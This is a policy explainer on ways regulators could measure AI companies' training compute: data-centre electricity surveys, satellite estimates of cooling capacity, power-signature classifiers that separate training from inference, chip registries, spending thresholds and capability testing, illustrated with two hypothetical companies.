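Some people have argued that overhang is a reason to build more powerful AI as fast as possible, so that no backlog of unused chips can form. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls racing ahead suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to align such systems. Overhang is a possible drawback of pausing that should be weighed against the time a pause gains.

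OpenAI's history is a small and imperfect test of whether training compute catches up after a drop. After GPT-5, Epoch AI wrote that the growth of training compute "could come back with a vengeance". Growth did resume with GPT-6 Astra, but that model used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4.5. Fivefold annual growth over the 19 months between their releases would have meant about 13 times as much. However, OpenAI chose to make GPT-5's run smaller and kept experimenting throughout, so a company coming out of a legal ban might behave differently.

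## What could regulators measure besides the number of chips?

A count of chips gives only the first term of the accounting identity, K. To work out how much training a company does, a regulator also needs the share of its chips that are running (a), the share of their time spent on training (s) and how efficiently they work (u).

Measuring how much AI chips are used is like estimating how much cash people hoard, but it should be easier. Central banks have to infer hoarding from seasonal swings and how often notes return to them. AI chips draw a lot of power in large buildings, and there are few enough operators that a government can require all of them to report.

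### Electricity and satellite images

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) is working towards a compulsory survey of data centres. In March 2026 it launched voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, asking 196 companies to report the energy use of at least one site each (EIA, 2026). In November it proposed an annual survey of all data centres of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 respondents, according to *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026). *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that the survey would start in 2027 and would also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling.

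A one-megawatt threshold is low enough that the survey would cover AI clusters of under a thousand H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI estimates that a typical mix of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 provided about 945 H100e per megawatt.

Electricity use mainly helps a regulator estimate a, the operational share. If a site has 500 MW of capacity but averages 50 MW over the year, most of its chips are probably unplugged or idle. Electricity use reveals little about s, because chips draw power for both training and inference. The figure also comes from the building's operator, who may rent space to several AI companies. In *Information is Power* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urges Congress to make reporting mandatory and to require a breakdown of each site's consumption. A yearly total reveals few commercial secrets, but a detailed breakdown would reveal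 more.

Where operators don't report, analysts can estimate capacity from satellite images. Chips turn the power they use into heat, so most large AI data centres have rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI counts the units, estimates how much heat each can remove from its size and fans, and calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

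IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the model estimated the total capacity of seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha at 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates can still be badly wrong when Epoch AI misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

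Converting power into a chip count adds another error. A site with 500 MW of IT power could run about 344,000 H100s, or enough newer GB200s to equal 605,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The user may also be unknown. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 199,000 H100e but marks its user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". The database covered about 46% of the world's running AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

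Satellite images are better for tracking a data centre's construction than its use, because the outside changes little once the site is complete. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, compares images with company announcements. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations.

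Thermal images might fill part of this gap. SatVu, which sells them, says they show which substations and cooling systems are under load. That would help estimate a. But heat alone doesn't show what kind of computing produced it, and the site in SatVu's demonstration image was a cryptocurrency mine, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

### Telling training from inference

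The simplest way to learn s is to ask whoever runs the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a "low-detail registry", in which operators record whether each job is training or inference, which model and project it belongs to, and how large it is. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so cloud companies could supply much of this information for them. The cloud companies already know how many chip-hours each customer buys, though not necessarily how the customer uses them. Google and Meta run many of their own chips, so they would be reporting on themselves. The registry gives only weak assurance, because nobody reruns the jobs to check the entries.

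Regulators could use physical measurements, such as power use, to check whether chips are training a model or answering users' requests. During training, the chip has to work backwards through the calculation to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forwards. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. Users' requests arrive irregularly, so answering them doesn't produce this regular pattern.

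Researchers have tried to detect these differences at three distances from the chip:

| Study | What it measures | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in chip readings, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | Nvidia chips only, at most eight at a time |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power entering one H200, ten million times a second | 97% accuracy | Needs a sensor beside the chip |
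| Kimpson and colleagues | Power entering a whole data centre, at least twice a second | Detects at least 96% of training runs | Simulated data |

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a way to detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip and trained a classifier to distinguish training from all other workloads. The readings contain no code, data or model weights, but they would reveal when a developer was training and on how many chips. An outside regulator would also need hardware that protects the readings from tampering. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty that would depend on this kind of monitoring.

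In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of a single chip running language models and other software. They found training easiest to recognise when the model updates its parameters. Their 97% figure comes from models that the classifier had not seen before.

A meter on the incoming power cable is the least intrusive of the three because the operator does not have to give anyone access to the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows the rhythm of training even as it drifts, which can happen when one slow chip delays every step. The program achieved its 96% on five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the operator made no attempt to hide the training. At that rate, a site that did only inference would set off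 about three false alarms a day, so an inspector would have to combine many recordings before drawing a conclusion. Other work with a similarly regular cycle can also trigger the program. Nobody has yet tested it at a real data centre.

These methods are better suited to estimating how much training a company does than to finding a rare violation. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier missed about 1% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. If 50 of a cloud company's 1,000 jobs are training, it would correctly flag about 49 of them and wrongly flag about 29 other jobs, so more than a third of its flags would be false. But those errors would barely change an estimate of a large company's training share.

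Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because the chips that generate the model's attempts may appear to be doing inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their methods converge. A physical classifier could then underestimate s even if it identified every calculation correctly. A regulator would need the developer's records to learn what the attempts were for.

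None of these methods directly measures u. For that, the regulator would also need to know how many useful calculations each job performed.

### Chip registries and sampled records

A chip registry lists who owns each chip and where it is. This gives a better measure of K than an estimate from sales, but as Rahman and Tajdari point out, the regulator also needs to know what the chips are doing.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally log a trace of the model they are training, and that inspectors examine the logs of a sample of chips. The developer would have to match each trace to a declared training run.

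Sampling makes this manageable. Suppose a company uses 1% of its chips for a run it has not declared. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random and the logs are reliable, they have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run. Sampling can also measure s. If a company spends 70% of its chip time on training, a random sample of 2,000 chip-hours would usually estimate s to within two percentage points, however large the fleet.

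*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the records that a stricter version would need. To make each run repeatable, the data centre would keep a "training transcript" containing saved copies of the model, the data, the settings and the random seed. An inspector could repeat a short stretch of the run and check that it leads from one saved copy of the model to the next. A complete transcript would also give the run's total FLOP, which training thresholds use, without estimating a, s or u.

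Inspection would seriously threaten secrecy, since the transcript contains a developer's most valuable property. It might be acceptable if inspectors worked inside the data centre and took nothing away. Rivals, and especially rival governments, would need a lot of confidence in that arrangement.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that shows how far such a scheme might go. Countries would accept continuous on-site checks of all chip use at declared clusters, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If inspectors could not be confident that the chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off. It is much easier to verify that chips are off than to verify what they are being used for. Chips need a server rack, power and cooling to run, so inspectors can see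 at a glance that chips stacked on a table are idle.

No government has adopted the full system. The cluster reports required by Executive Order 14110 would have created a partial registry, with no record of how companies used the chips. Some researchers hope to build the checks into the hardware, so a chip could prove it had not performed certain operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one such framework, FlexHEG, as still in early design.

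### Company spending

Governments could also regulate a company once it spends enough on AI, whatever models it trains. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) includes a sample law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Governments could choose a different amount or count only spending on compute.

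Spending on R&D compute is roughly K × a × s converted into money. It includes the experiments that training thresholds leave out, and it doesn't depend on u, because an hour of chip time costs the same however efficiently the developer uses it. Companies already have to keep accounts. A private company would give up a moderate amount of secrecy, because it would have to tell the regulator how it divides its budget.

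Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that training compute is becoming a poor guide to risk and harder to define. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They also ask how to count compute if models keep learning after release. If all the compute used to run them counted as training, the threshold would cover far too much. It is also unclear whether a new model should be regulated because it uses a better design that a regulated model discovered. The European Commission has settled some such questions, including how to count synthetic data, but American states could each settle them differently.

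They also point out that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an important algorithm from theft, or to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as whole companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve products one at a time because a finished drug rarely changes.

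The most serious objection is that a spending trigger misses small companies with powerful models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the Chinese company DeepSeek as its example and advises against generic developer-level thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI agreed, and its comments on the draft favored compute thresholds combined with other measures for now. Denain and Wu's figures support the objection, since MiniMax and Z.ai each spent far less than $1 billion a year on R&D compute. However, the sample law would also count salaries and other costs.

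Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the companies with the most advanced models would need special oversight even if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller companies. They admit they have no very good answer for the smaller companies. They are more confident about companies that might split their spending among subsidiaries, because banking law already treats firms under common control as one, and there are so few frontier companies that an attempt would be obvious.

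Falling compute prices would also weaken a fixed spending trigger. If prices keep falling at the recent rate, $1 billion will buy about three times as much R&D compute in three years as it does now. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a training threshold, but it would still need some.

A regulator would also have to decide which costs to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything spent on a project, itemised, except work done only to reduce risks to society. It argues that counting only the final run and leaving out abandoned work lets developers omit much of the development process. The Commission's narrower count suits a threshold for a single model but would be wrong for measuring how much R&D a company does.

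### Tests of what models can do

Regulators could test the models themselves instead of measuring compute. These tests don't reveal any term of the accounting identity, but they could find a dangerous model that a training threshold misses.

Test results are hard to use for deciding who is regulated. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring new duties. Some dangers may also appear during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds based on risk evaluations promising but notes practical problems with them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that regulators more commonly use compute, revenue or spending.

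These objections are much weaker if something else triggers the duty to test. The EU already uses training compute as the trigger. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company above the spending threshold might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found and how it had looked for them. It could not avoid that duty by not testing. Outside testers would need access to unreleased models. Such access is more sensitive than a power reading but reveals less than a full training transcript.

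### Two companies with the same chips

Suppose that companies A and B each hold 500,000 H100e. Both have 90% of their chips running and achieve 35% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. A spends 70% of its chip time on training, including experiments, and B spends 20%. The rest serves users. With chip time at $2 an hour, a regulator would find:

| Measure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | 500,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
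| IT power needed by running chips | about 476 MW | about 476 MW |
| All compute spending in a year | $7.9 billion | $7.9 billion |
| R&D compute spending in a year | $5.5 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Training share, according to a classifier | 70% | 22% |
| Training compute in a year | 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 9.8 × 10^26 FLOP |

Chips, power capacity and total spending are the same for both companies. The classifier row applies Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, which make B's training share look only slightly higher than it is. If half of each company's training time went to generating attempts for reinforcement learning, and the classifier labeled all of that time as inference, the measured training shares would be about 37% for A and 13% for B. The regulator could still tell which company trained more, but would badly underestimate both shares.

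Regulators could measure annual electricity use, which might differ between A and B. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, inference uses less power on average than training, and with their settings B would use about a fifth less electricity than A. But A's use would also drop by a fifth if it switched off a fifth of its running chips, so the regulator could not be sure of the cause of a lower reading.

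A regulator could tell the companies apart by their R&D spending only if it saw the amounts. Both spend more than $1 billion, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover both. B's R&D compute alone would cost less than $1 billion only if B cut its training share below 13%.

The chip count still helps a regulator judge what either company could do next. Each could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a week if it moved every running chip to training. B may already have the more capable model, trained the year before and now serving its users. A regulator could discover this only by testing the model.
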